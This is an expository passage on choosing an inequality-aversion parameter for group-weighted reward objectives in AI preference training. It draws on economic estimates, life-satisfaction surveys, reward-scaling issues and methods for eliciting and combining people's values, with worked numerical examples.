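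The calculation assumes that the observed leak is the largest a donor would accept. A government that keeps giving after losing 94 per cent might also have tolerated a loss of 97 per cent, which would make the estimate too low. If the government was unaware of the losses, or gave aid for diplomatic reasons, the estimate does not measure its aversion to inequality.

### The numbers that governments adopted

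Governments have to choose a value before researchers agree on one. The best-known dispute is over the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, which used a value of 1. According to Del Campo and colleagues, the economist Partha Dasgupta replied that values from 1.5 to 3 were more reasonable. William Nordhaus chose 2 so that his model would match observed interest and savings rates, and later lowered it to 1.45.

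In this dispute, the parameter compares people living at different times. Governments use it to set the discount rate, which determines how much a future benefit is worth today. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the UK government's guidance on appraising public projects, gives the formula

discount rate = ρ + μ·g

where ρ covers impatience and the risk of catastrophe, μ is the elasticity of marginal utility and g is the expected growth in consumption per person. The Treasury sets ρ at 1.5 per cent, μ at 1 and g at 2 per cent, so the rate is 3.5 per cent. A benefit of £100 in 30 years is then worth about £36 today. With μ = 1.5 it would be worth £27, and with μ = 3 only £11.

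A higher value favors the present over the future, because future people will probably be richer and the formula gives less weight to the rich. In comparisons between countries at a single time, a higher value favors the poor, who stand to lose from climate change. Someone who thinks rich countries should do more about the climate could therefore want a low value for comparisons over time and a high one for comparisons between countries. The Stern Review's main results applied the parameter only over time and did not give extra weight to people in poor countries.

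The Treasury cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the United Kingdom but keeps the 1.0 from its 2003 guidance without saying why. It also commissioned an independent review of its approach to discounting after several stakeholders raised concerns (HM Treasury, 2025). The review's conclusions came out on 30 June 2026, so the figure may change. Official estimates of the cost of carbon emissions have also used 1 to compare richer and poorer people, in the United Kingdom from 2002 and more recently in Germany. Del Campo and colleagues say that 1 is probably the most common value in climate economics and that few who use it have justified it.

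For health, the Treasury drops the μ·g term and discounts at 1.5 per cent, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. It therefore sets μ to 1 for consumption and, in effect, to 0 for health.

Governments can also use the parameter to weight costs and benefits by who receives them. With a value of 1, a pound for someone on half the average income counts as two pounds. The 2026 edition of the UK guidance encourages such distributional weights more strongly where they are relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. In the United States, the final 2023 version of Circular A-4, the Biden administration's guidance on regulation, included distributional weights, which the conservative group CPAC attacked as subjective. The White House ordered the budget office to revoke the circular, and *Comparing the Draft and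 Final Circular A-4* records that the office did so in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

### Differences of method and differences of subject

| Method | Source | People or countries | What is unequal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between societies | Hurley and colleagues | 671 people in Ontario | Income | Mean 3.27; median just above 3 |
| Choice between societies | Hurley and colleagues | 650 people in Ontario | Healthy life expectancy | Mean 1.17; two groups near 0.3 and 7.3 |
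| Choice between societies | Hurley and colleagues | 643 people in Ontario | Health gaps that follow income | Median 3.2 to 6.9 |
| Choice between cleanup programs | Cropper and colleagues | 913 people in the US | Risk of disease | Median 2.8; mean 0.72 (λ, a different scale) |
| Coin flip | Cropper and colleagues | Same 913 people | Own winnings | Median 0.74 (risk aversion) |
| Leaky bucket | Cropper and colleagues | Same 913 people | Income | Mean 0.21 |
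| Equal sacrifice in income tax | Review by Kot and Paradowski | 20 rich countries | Income | 1 to 1.79 |
| Shape of the income distribution | Kot and Paradowski | 55 countries | Income | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Losses in foreign aid | Del Campo and colleagues | Seven donors to Zambia | Consumption | 0.52 to 0.74 |
| Official discounting | HM Treasury | United Kingdom | Consumption over time | 1 |

For income alone, the survey averages run from 0.21 to 3.27, so method must account for much of the spread. Del Campo and colleagues found that values depended on whether the question identified someone who would lose, with no visible difference between hypothetical and actual choices. Foreign aid gives values below 1, but a survey about the worldwide distribution of income found values from 2 to 3, which suggests that a lack of concern for foreigners does not explain the low values from aid. The survey's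 respondents compared distributions and did not take money from anyone in particular.

The effect of subject matter is harder to isolate. Cropper and colleagues concluded that people are more averse to inequality in health risks than in income, but they used a leaky bucket for income and a choice between distributions for health. Hurley and colleagues used one method for both and found that people were, on average, more averse to inequality in income than in health. Their comparison is also imperfect, because the gaps and gains differed in size. The richest fifth in their survey had 9.3 times the income of the poorest, while the healthiest lived only 1.2 times as long as the least healthy, and the less equal policy raised average income by 10 per cent but average life expectancy by only 1 per cent. The best evidence that subject matter has an effect is the stronger reaction to health gaps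 that follow income, because both questions used the same method and the same unit, years of healthy life.

If a developer used these income values in the worked example, the American leaky-bucket average would lead them to train P, and the tax estimates or the Ontario mean of 3.27 would lead them to train Q. Hurley and colleagues also analysed the Ontario answers with a second statistical model, which gave a mean of 4.4. That is above the switch point of 3.48, so the same answers would then lead the developer to train R.

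## Can values estimated for income be used for model rewards?

A developer cannot use an income estimate directly as α in a training objective. Converting it requires knowing how fast the value of money falls as people get richer and where the zero point of the model's rewards lies, and neither can be determined from preference data. Income studies also deal with the distribution of money and give more weight to poorer people, whereas an alignment objective gives more weight to groups that the model serves worse. An alignment objective would therefore give a high weight to a rich group that a chatbot serves badly, even though an income study would give that group a low one.

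### Separating the value of money from the value of equality

Someone might prefer to give money to a poor person rather than a rich one for two reasons. An extra pound may benefit the poor person more, and a benefit of a given size may matter more when it goes to someone badly off. The income exponent ε reflects both reasons. Group utilities are supposed to measure the benefit itself, so α should reflect only the second.

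Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, works out how the two combine. Suppose a person with income y has the utility

u = y^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. A 1 per cent rise in income then cuts the personal value of another pound by about η per cent. If η is below 1, putting this u into the isoelastic welfare function gives a multiple of y raised to the power (1−η)(1−α). A welfare function applied directly to income has y raised to the power 1−ε. The two functions rank income distributions identically when

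1 − ε = (1 − η)(1 − α)

which rearranges to

ε = η + α(1 − η)

An estimate of ε = 0.8 is therefore consistent with many combinations of η and α. The next table shows three of them, with the policy each α selects in the worked example.

| η | α | ε | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | P |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Q |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Q |

People matching any of these rows would make the same choices between income distributions, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a survey about income alone. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that economists typically assume ε comes entirely from the falling value of extra money as income rises, which makes α zero.

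With a separate estimate of η, a researcher can solve for α:

α = (ε − η) / (1 − η)

The converted value is very sensitive to η. The Ontario survey's mean ε of 3.27 becomes an α of about 5.5 if η is 0.5, and about 12 if η is 0.8. Using that mean without conversion leads to choosing Q, while using either converted value leads to choosing R. Conversion lowers small estimates instead of raising them. In Cropper and colleagues' survey of Americans, the leaky-bucket question gave a mean ε of 0.21, and the median answer to the coin-flip question implied an η of about 0.74. Together, these give an α of about −2, meaning that people would rather give a unit of utility to someone who already had more. More plausibly, the two questions measured different things.

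The conversion fails when η is 1 or more, and Kaplow reports that most estimates are at least 1. Above 1, the formula for u gives negative utilities, which the isoelastic welfare function cannot handle. Using the equation for ε anyway would make ε fall as α rises.

At η = 1, utility is the logarithm of income, and a more general version of the equation applies:

ε = η + α × (percentage rise in utility from a 1 per cent rise in income)

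Kaplow compares people with incomes of $10,000 and $100,000. A dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person, but the two utilities are 9.2 and 11.5, a ratio of only 1.25. Choosing α = 1 instead of α = 0 therefore raises the poorer person's relative weight only from 10 to 12.5. Measuring income in thousands of dollars changes the utilities to 2.3 and 4.6, and the weight rises to 20. In tens of thousands, the poorer person's utility is zero and the weight is infinite.

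Changing the unit of income raises or lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, which moves the zero point. Kaplow argues that evidence should decide where zero lies. It could be the income below which life would not be worth living, and people's choices to accept or avoid a risk of death give some evidence of that level.

### A survey about utility itself

Layard and Oparina avoided the conversion by asking about life satisfaction, which they treat as a measure of utility. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults for them. Respondents first rated their own lives from 0 to 10. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from each level from 3 to 9, with the importance of going from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The last column below shows the isoelastic formula's weights for α = 0.48, scaled to 100 at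 level 2.

| Starting level | Median answer | Formula with α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 | 49 | 49 |

Under the formula, a person's weight is proportional to u^(−α), so the logarithm of the weight falls linearly as the logarithm of u rises. Layard and Oparina estimated the slope by median regression, which reduces the influence of extreme answers, and got α = 0.48 with a standard error of 0.013. An ordinary regression gave 0.62. In the worked example, both values lead to choosing Q.

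A single α fits the median answers only roughly, since they imply an α of about 0.27 between levels 3 and 6 and about 1.1 between levels 6 and 8. Layard and Oparina checked the fit on the individual answers and found only a slight departure from the formula, at the top of the scale.

The researchers note that α = 0.48 is close to the values from income transfers, which usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and below the values of 1 to more than 3 from comparisons of whole societies. But if money loses value as people get richer, ε should be higher than α. With α = 0.48 and η = 0.5, for example, ε should be 0.74. So the similarity to the transfer studies doesn't show that people treat income and utility alike, and may just reflect how the researchers asked the question.

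Comprehension was a more serious problem. About 21 per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their α was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. People who struggled tended to give every level the same importance, which pulls the overall estimate towards zero. But those who understood the questions also had more education on average, so clearer questions wouldn't necessarily have raised the overall estimate to 0.61.

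The 0-to-100 scale also prevented respondents from rating an improvement from a higher starting point, such as 8 to 9, above the one from 2 to 3. The main analysis drops 353 answers of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and the alternative treatment of those answers lowers α to 0.42. Layard and Oparina also use the importance ratings as if they were choices between people. They compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Using the median ratings, the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000. Respondents were thinking about limited budgets, but they never had to accept or reject such an exchange.

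Answers varied with the respondent's own position, as they had in the income studies. The estimate was 0.53 for people whose own satisfaction was 2 or less and 0.14 for those at 10. A value of 0.14 would select P in the worked example.

### Gambles with other people's lives

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, found much stronger aversion with a different method. They recruited 300 people in the UK and described five imaginary lives, which participants typically rated 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Acting as policymakers, participants chose between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would improve some lives but worsen others. The share of people made worse off started at one half and, if a participant refused the policy, fell in steps to as little as one in a million.

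For policies without a risk of death, the median participant treated a two-point loss as four times as important as a two-point gain. When the gamble affected only the participant's own life, the ratio was 2.2.

Layard and Oparina make the two surveys comparable by setting the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising it from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only about 2 to 13 in Cooper and colleagues', depending on how one combines the participants' answers. The isoelastic formula matches the second range with an α between roughly 1.8 and 3.5. Estimates therefore differ by method for life satisfaction, as they do for income, so measuring something closer to utility does not remove the gap.

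The high values also have weaknesses. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, so dislike of personal risk may have influenced their answers. People may also treat a tiny chance as larger than it is. The lower end of the range, 1.8, comes from a calculation that corrects for this, but Cooper and colleagues had to extrapolate the correction because nobody had measured it for probabilities below 1 per cent.

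Their personal gambles also raise doubts about treating life satisfaction as utility. If people care more about losing two points than about gaining two, a point may be worth less to them at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Part of the aversion to inequality in life satisfaction would then come from the declining value of a point, just as part of ε comes from the declining value of a pound. Roughly, a factor of 2.2 in the fourfold ratio reflects how people weigh losses against gains in their own lives, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for inequality between people.

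### Rewards have no natural zero

Life satisfaction at least has labelled ends, from "not at all" to "completely" satisfied, but the position of zero still affects the estimate. If the scale were numbered from 1 to 11, the median answers at the two ends of Layard and Oparina's list would imply an α of about 0.58 instead of 0.48. If level 2 counted as zero, they would imply 0.27.

A learned reward doesn't even have labels, and the Bradley–Terry model fits people's comparisons equally well if any constant is added to the reward. The constant can differ between groups, and even between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. Adding these constants doesn't change the utilitarian ranking of policies, but it can change the ranking for any other α.

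In the worked example, subtracting 0.25 from every utility leaves P with 0.65 and 0.05, Q with 0.50 and 0.17, and R with 0.27 and 0.25. At α = 2, Q originally scored higher than R, by 0.538 to 0.510. After the subtraction, R scores higher, by 0.260 to 0.254, although no group has changed its preferences. The switch points move as follows.

| Constant added to every utility | Switch from P to Q | Switch from Q to R |
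|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 3.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 6.75 |

An α of 2 from one project and an α of 4 from another may therefore express the same judgement.

In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) treat the scale for measuring well-being as one of the ethical choices that a user of the isoelastic function has to make. The function requires a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero and allows us to say that one person has twice as much well-being as another. The user also has to choose the degree of inequality aversion, but a value for it means little until the scale is settled.

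### The unit depends on the choice model

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which option the exponential family selects, but changing the unit of reward can. In the worked example with k = 5, the family selects Q, but it selects R if every reward is doubled.

The unit of reward depends on the choice model as much as on the data. Park and colleagues allow any symmetric, increasing function to turn a difference in rewards into a probability, such as the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. If 75 per cent of people prefer one response to another, the logistic function gives a reward difference of 1.10, while a function based on the normal distribution gives 0.67. For a 95 per cent preference, the differences are 2.94 and 1.64. The first pair differs by a factor of 1.63 and the second by 1.79, so no single multiplier converts one set of rewards into the other.

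A group's rewards also depend on how consistently its members answer. Cooper and colleagues' model of the personal gambles gives each participant a sensitivity σ, which multiplies the utilities:

Pr(accept gamble) = exp(σ·u_gamble) / (exp(σ·u_gamble) + exp(σ·u_sure))

A high σ means small differences in utility lead to predictable choices. The Bradley–Terry model in RLHF has no separate σ, so more consistent choices appear as stronger preferences. Suppose two groups care equally about the difference between two responses, but one chooses the better response 90 per cent of the time and the other, answering in a hurry, 60 per cent. The fitted reward difference is 2.20 for the first group and 0.41 for the second.

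Multiplying all of one group's utilities by c in this way multiplies its term in the isoelastic sum by c^(1−α). Doubling a group's rewards therefore doubles its influence at α = 0 and halves it at α = 2, but leaves the Nash ranking (α = 1) unchanged. At most values of α, a group's weight would depend partly on how careful its annotators were.

### Ways to fix the scale

One option is to measure each group's gain over a reference model, such as the model before preference training. The subtraction removes any constant from the group's reward and makes zero mean no change from the reference. But the objective then compares improvements instead of how well each group is served, so a group that the reference model served badly gets no extra weight for starting lower. A policy that makes any group worse off than the reference also gives that group a negative utility, which the formula cannot use.

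Another is to divide each group's reward by the best it could achieve, for example from a model trained for that group alone. This removes differences in the unit, though it still needs a zero. Using both steps gives

u = (r − r_reference) / (r_best − r_reference)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the group receives. No added constant or change of unit affects it. Cooper and colleagues scale people's utilities in a similar way when they report results, with death at 0 and the best of the five lives at 1.

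To see how much these choices matter, suppose the reference model gives A a reward of 0.40 and B a reward of 0.25, and the best achievable rewards are 1.00 for A and 0.60 for B. Each cell below lists A's utility, then B's.

| Measure of utility | P | Q | R | Best policy as α rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.50 | P, then Q, then R |
| Gain over the reference | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.25 | P, then Q |
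| Share of the best reward | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.83 | Q throughout |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.83, 0.14 | 0.58, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.71 | Q throughout |

With either of the last two measures, the developer would train Q whatever the value of α. R is no longer the equal option, because it gives A a much smaller share of what A could have had. Other reference points could favor P or R, so the choice of scale may determine which option the developer trains, regardless of α.

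Each measure implies a view of what equality means. Dividing each group's reward by the best it could achieve treats two groups as equally well served when each gets half of its best, even if one of them has little to gain from any model. The best achievable reward is also hard to find, because finding it requires a separate model for each group and it changes whenever the underlying model improves.

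When applying their results to national statistics, Cooper and colleagues instead divide each participant's curve by its standard deviation over the current UK distribution of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving everyone equal "voting" power. A developer could likewise divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation over a fixed set of responses. This corrects for differences between careful and careless annotators, but it also magnifies the preferences of a group that barely cares which response it gets.

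As a modest counterpart to Kaplow's suggestion about risks of death, a chatbot developer could include "no answer" among the options that people compare and set its reward to zero for every group. A reward of zero would then mean that a response is only as good as no answer. Some useful policies might score below zero for some groups, and the developer would still need to choose a unit for the rewards.

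### What a group average hides

A group's utility is usually an average, so the objective ignores inequality among its members. Group B's utility of 0.42 under policy Q could mean that every member has 0.42, or that half have 0.62 and the other half 0.22. In the second case, the two halves would score about 0.37 under Nash welfare, which uses the geometric mean, and 0.32 at α = 2.

The difference is large enough to change the choice. Suppose B is divided in this way under Q, while everyone under P and R gets their group's average. If the developer applies the formula to individuals and keeps the two groups' total weights equal, the α at which the choice switches from Q to R falls from 3.48 to about 1.23. At α = 2, the developer would choose Q using group averages but R using individual utilities.

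Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, provide a formula with a separate parameter for each kind of inequality. It first gives each group j a score based on its m members:

g_j = ( (1/m) Σ x_jk^(1−ω) )^(1/(1−ω))

It then combines the scores of the n groups:

W = ( (1/n) Σ g_j^(1−β) )^(1/(1−β))

Here x_jk is the income of person k in group j, ω is the aversion to inequality within groups, and β is the aversion to inequality between them. If ω is zero, g_j is the plain average and only gaps between groups matter. Alignment objectives that use group averages are this special case, and their α corresponds to β. If β and ω are equal, the two steps reduce to one formula over all individuals that ignores group boundaries.

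Fleurbaey and colleagues recommend β at least as high as ω, because many people find gaps between groups, such as racial gaps in income, especially unfair. They also cite criticism that research on inequality of opportunity ignores inequality within groups. Some inequality within groups may come from circumstances that nobody recorded, and the same is likely in preference data. If the developer knows only annotators' countries, a national average will hide how badly a religious minority in one country is served.

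A single reward model fitted to a group's pooled answers may get the group's average reward slightly wrong. Suppose half of the group prefers one response to another 90 per cent of the time and the other half is indifferent. The reward differences for the two halves are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. The pooled answers favour the first response 70 per cent of the time, so the model gives a difference of 0.85. Disagreement within a group therefore makes its preferences look weaker than the average of its members' preferences.

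### Splitting and weighting groups

Zhong and colleagues allow a party in their framework to be one person or a group with several annotators, and they leave the list of parties and their weights to whoever uses the method. Both decisions affect the objective at any given α. If w_A and w_B are the weights that the developer assigns, a small gain to A counts

(w_A / w_B) × (u_A / u_B)^(−α)

times as much as an equal gain to B. The table shows the effect on the worked example when all members of a group have the same utility.

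| Groups and weights | w_A : w_B | Switch from P to Q | Switch from Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, equal weights | 1 : 1 | 0.27 | 3.48 |
| B split into two groups, equal weights | 1 : 2 | none (Q is best from α = 0) | 1.16 |
| A split into two groups, equal weights | 2 : 1 | 1.10 | 5.97 |
| Weighted by population, A four times as large | 4 : 1 | 1.92 | 8.63 |
| Weighted by population, B four times as large | 1 : 4 | none (R is best throughout) | none |

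At α = 2, the choices in the five rows are Q, R, Q, Q and R. In the second and third rows, only the way the developer divides the population has changed. Someone who wanted more influence for B's preferences could get it by arguing that B was really two communities, without mentioning inequality aversion.

With population weighting, splitting a group into two parts with the same utility doesn't change the score, because the parts' weights add up to the old weight. If the parts have different utilities, the split can still change the score at any α above zero, but only because it reveals inequality that the group's average did not show. However, a small minority needs a higher α to get the same protection under population weighting.

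## Can the people affected be asked for a value?

A developer could ask the people the model will serve for a value of α instead of borrowing one from economics. Few could name a number, but most could say which of two outcomes they prefer, and each choice rules out part of the range. A handful of consistent answers gives a usable interval for one person. The harder tasks are making sure the questions describe what the respondent cares about and combining the answers of people who disagree.

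### Bounding α from choices

If a respondent compares the policies from the worked example, P (0.90, 0.30), Q (0.75, 0.42) and R (0.52, 0.50), and prefers Q to both P and R, their α lies between the two switch points, 0.27 and 3.48. The preference over P sets the lower bound, and the preference over R sets the upper one. Comparing more pairs narrows the interval, and these pairs can include outcomes that no real policy produces. The last pair in the table has a switch point of exactly 2, because at α = 2 the formula compares sums of reciprocals, and both sums are 3.75.

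| Question | Switch point | Answer | Interval for α so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q? | 0.27 | Q | above 0.27 |
| Q or R? | 3.48 | Q | 0.27 to 3.48 |
| P or R? | 1.13 | R | 1.13 to 3.48 |
| (0.80, 0.40) or (0.60, 0.48)? | 2 | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.13 to 2 |

A developer who could train only P, Q or R would stop after the second question, since Q is best throughout the interval. The other two questions help only if the developer wants to apply the respondent's judgement to policies that don't exist yet.

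The intervals assume that the respondent gives both groups equal weight. Someone with α = 0 who thinks group B's interests deserve 1.3 times the weight of A's would also choose Q over P. Repeating the question with the groups swapped can reveal the unequal weighting. That respondent would choose the less equal outcome, (0.30, 0.90), while someone who chose Q out of inequality aversion would choose the more equal one, (0.42, 0.75).

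With three or more groups, one answer may not narrow α to a single interval. Compare the outcomes (1.00, 0.35, 0.35) and (0.70, 0.65, 0.28). The first has the higher total and the higher minimum, but the second has the higher product. The second is better when α is between about 0.69 and 3.14, and the first is better outside that range. A respondent who picks the first could therefore be close to utilitarian or strongly averse to inequality, and the interviewer would need to ask another question to find out which.

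### Learning the function from many answers

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how to estimate the welfare function behind a decision-maker's past choices, such as health officials' decisions to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assume the function is a power mean with a weight for each person, so the unknowns are the weights and the exponent p, which equals 1 − α.

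The decision-maker can provide two kinds of data. In the first, they state a welfare value for each outcome, on the same scale as the utilities. If the weights are known, a single exact answer determines α. For example, someone who says that policy P is as good as both groups having 0.45 has an α of 2. An answer of 0.47 would instead imply an α of about 1.7, and 0.43 about 2.4, so small errors matter. In the second, the decision-maker only says which of two outcomes is better, which is easier to answer and closer to what past decisions reveal.

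For comparisons, Pardeshi and colleagues prove a limit on how badly the fitted function can predict new answers. With d people, known weights and n comparisons, its error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at most

16 · √( (2(log₂ d + 1) · ln(n + 1) + ln(8/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown too, it grows roughly in proportion to d·log d, because every person adds a weight to estimate.

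The formula shows how the number of comparisons needed grows, but it is no use for planning a survey. For 18 people and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about four million comparisons to guarantee an error rate within ten percentage points of the best, or about 300 million when the weights are unknown. Bounds of this kind have to hold even for the worst possible data, and ordinary data need far fewer comparisons.

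Noisy answers further increase the number of comparisons needed. If a fixed share ρ of the answers is wrong at random, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 4 at 25 per cent, and 25 at 40 per cent.

Pardeshi and colleagues also study a more realistic kind of noise, in which people make more mistakes when two outcomes are nearly as good as each other:

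Pr(u preferred to v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(ln M(u) − ln M(v))))

Here M is the power mean and τ measures how reliably the person answers. With τ = 10, someone whose α is 1 would choose Q over P only 68 per cent of the time. In the interval method, the most useful pairs for dividing an interval have switch points close to the respondent's α, where the two outcomes seem almost equally good and the answers are least reliable. A single mistaken answer can also put the interval in the wrong place, so a researcher should fit a probability model to all the answers instead of treating each as a strict bound.

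The experiments use real people's utilities but simulated moral judgements. The utilities come from earlier work with a US non-profit that delivers donated food. Researchers had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued sending a donation to each of several hundred recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues then generated welfare judgements from a chosen exponent and random weights, added noise, and tested whether their algorithm could recover the exponent and weights. The algorithm tries 71 exponents, equivalent to values of α from −2.5 to 4.5, and fits the weights for each.

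For stated welfare values, the true α was −1.72, which favors the better-off. The estimates moved closer to it as the noise fell and the number of samples grew. For comparisons, the true α was 2.62, and the estimates varied more. Repeating the comparisons with α = −0.62 gave steadier results. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing the exponent p affects the fit less when p is negative, which means α is above 1. If so, comparisons are least informative in the range that matters most to a developer choosing between Nash and maximin welfare.

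In a separate simulation with artificial utilities and a true α of 0.1, noise left only 71.4 per cent of the training answers correct on average. When the weights were known, the fitted functions still predicted more than 93 per cent of noise-free answers. This is good evidence that the method copes with noise, but weaker evidence that it finds the right α, because functions with different values of α agree about most pairs of outcomes. The experiments also did not test the method on people's answers to questions about inequality.

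### Knowing the utilities first

The method also assumes that the researcher knows each person's utility for every outcome, and Pardeshi and colleagues list errors in those utilities as a problem for future work. Ordinary preference data may not contain enough information to estimate the utilities. Suppose half of a population likes a model's answer to one prompt and half likes its answer to another. If the same half likes both answers, the model serves those people well and everyone else badly. If each half likes a different answer, the model serves everyone equally. A researcher who asks each person about only one of the prompts sees a fifty-fifty split on each prompt in either case.

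Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. One comparison per person is enough to find the outcome with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities are spread. Learning the spread takes either two comparisons per person or one graded comparison in which people respond only if their preference is strong. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response and that everyone's utilities are on a common scale. One comparison per person is enough for a developer who records group membership and compares only group averages, but not for one who wants to apply α to individuals.

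### When an answer depends on other cases

Comparisons are also problematic when they concern one case at a time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that such questions can fail to detect even a very strong concern for equality. In its example, a system will hand out two equally valuable goods, one in each of two cases, and each good can go to person A or person B. Of the four possible rules, one gives both goods to A, one gives both to B, and two give one good to each person. An egalitarian wants one of the last two.

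A researcher now asks this egalitarian who should get the good in the first case. The egalitarian would choose whoever doesn't get the second good. But the question doesn't mention the second good, so equality gives equally strong reasons to answer A or B. The same is true of the second case.

The answers then depend on whatever else the respondent cares about. Suppose the respondent gives equality 90 per cent of the weight and helping family 10 per cent, and A is a relative. They will tend to choose A in both cases, so a standard learning method will assign all the weight to family. The resulting rule gives both goods to A, which scores 0.10 on the respondent's own scale, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. More data does not help, since in cases like this, as Flanigan and Si prove, the answers are compatible with any weight on equality from zero up to, but not including, 100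 per cent.

The result depends on perfect symmetry between the possible ways of deciding the other cases. With less symmetry, the answers contain some information about equality, but a learner can still misread it. Someone who wants A to receive 55 per cent of the goods and B 45 per cent may slightly favor A in every case, and a learner that treats the cases independently will give everything to A. Flanigan and Si also assume that respondents give equal consideration to every way the other cases might go. A respondent might instead assume that the other cases will follow current practice, and their answer would then reflect an assumption that the researcher never sees.

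A similar problem affects α. Suppose that on each of two equally common prompts, a model can favor group A with utilities of 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B, favor B with the reverse, or compromise with 0.55 for both. Asked about one prompt, a respondent with α = 2 prefers the compromise, because either unequal response is only as good as giving both groups 0.45. Compromising on both prompts gives each group an average of 0.55, but favoring A on one and B on the other gives each group 0.60, which the same respondent would prefer when judging the model as a whole. The respondent answered sincerely and had the same α in both judgements, but the developer applied it to single responses when the respondent cared about averages.

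Questions about whole rules avoid the difficulty, because a rule covers every case. The comparisons between P, Q and R are questions about whole rules, provided that respondents understand each utility as a group's average over everything the model does. But an average utility of 0.42 means little to most people, while they can judge two responses to a prompt. A question about one case could instead state what happens in all the others. This is easy with two goods but impractical with millions of prompts.

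Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. For example, if someone said that nobody should lose out in the long run, the learner would stop treating that person's answers as independent. Flanigan and Si have not tested this method. It also cannot recover a priority that does not affect the comparisons, so questions about whole rules would still be necessary in the worst cases.

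They also recommend letting people say that they are indifferent or torn. In transcripts of 20 interviews about allocating kidneys, they found some sign of indecision in 18 of the participants. In one set of simulations, a learner that used such answers had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, compared with 0.34 for one that ignored them. Indifference is especially informative about α, because a respondent who considers Q and R equally good has an α of about 3.48. A respondent who is torn between them may have no settled value.

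Another way to cover every case at once is to ask people to choose a general principle. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game in which four players harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had the best fields. In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among people who did not yet know their own position as among those who did. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth, which replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording may matter here as it did in the leaky-bucket surveys. In the first study, among people who did not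 know their position, mentions of fairness explained 51 per cent of the variation in choices and attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent. However, people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying the choice. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so their answers support some priority for the worst-off but cannot distinguish an α of 2 from maximin.

### Combining different people's values

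Different people would give different values even if the questions were perfect. Suppose five people answer, three with α = 0 and two with α = 4. The first three prefer P and the other two prefer R. The developer has to train one model and could combine the answers in several ways.

| Method | Result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median α | 0 | P |
| Average of the five M scores | P 0.509, Q 0.552, R 0.510 | Q |
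| Average of the five W scores | P −4.40, Q −1.41, R −1.40 | R |
| Full distribution | three people for P, two for R | none without a further rule |

The median gives the same answer in every paper's notation, and it still works if someone chooses maximin, which would make the mean infinite. With two equally weighted groups, each pair of policies has at most one switch point, so the policy the median selects never loses a majority vote against another. This guarantee fails with three groups. If five people have values of 0, 0.5, 1, 4 and 6, the median of 1 selects (0.70, 0.65, 0.28) over (1.00, 0.35, 0.35), although four of the five prefer the second.

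The median also doesn't reflect how strongly the others disagree. In the main example, it would still be zero if the two people with α = 4 had chosen maximin. It can also be a value that almost nobody holds, as it was in Hurley and colleagues' Ontario survey on health.

Averaging welfare functions accounts for how much each person thinks is at stake. It selects Q in the example because both camps consider Q nearly as good as their favorite. But the result depends on the version of the formula, because M and W are on different scales. At α = 4, W ranges from −12.8 for P to −5.0 for R, while at α = 0 it ranges only from 1.02 to 1.20, so the two inequality-averse respondents outweigh the other three. If the utilities are expressed as percentages, the three outweigh the two and P wins.

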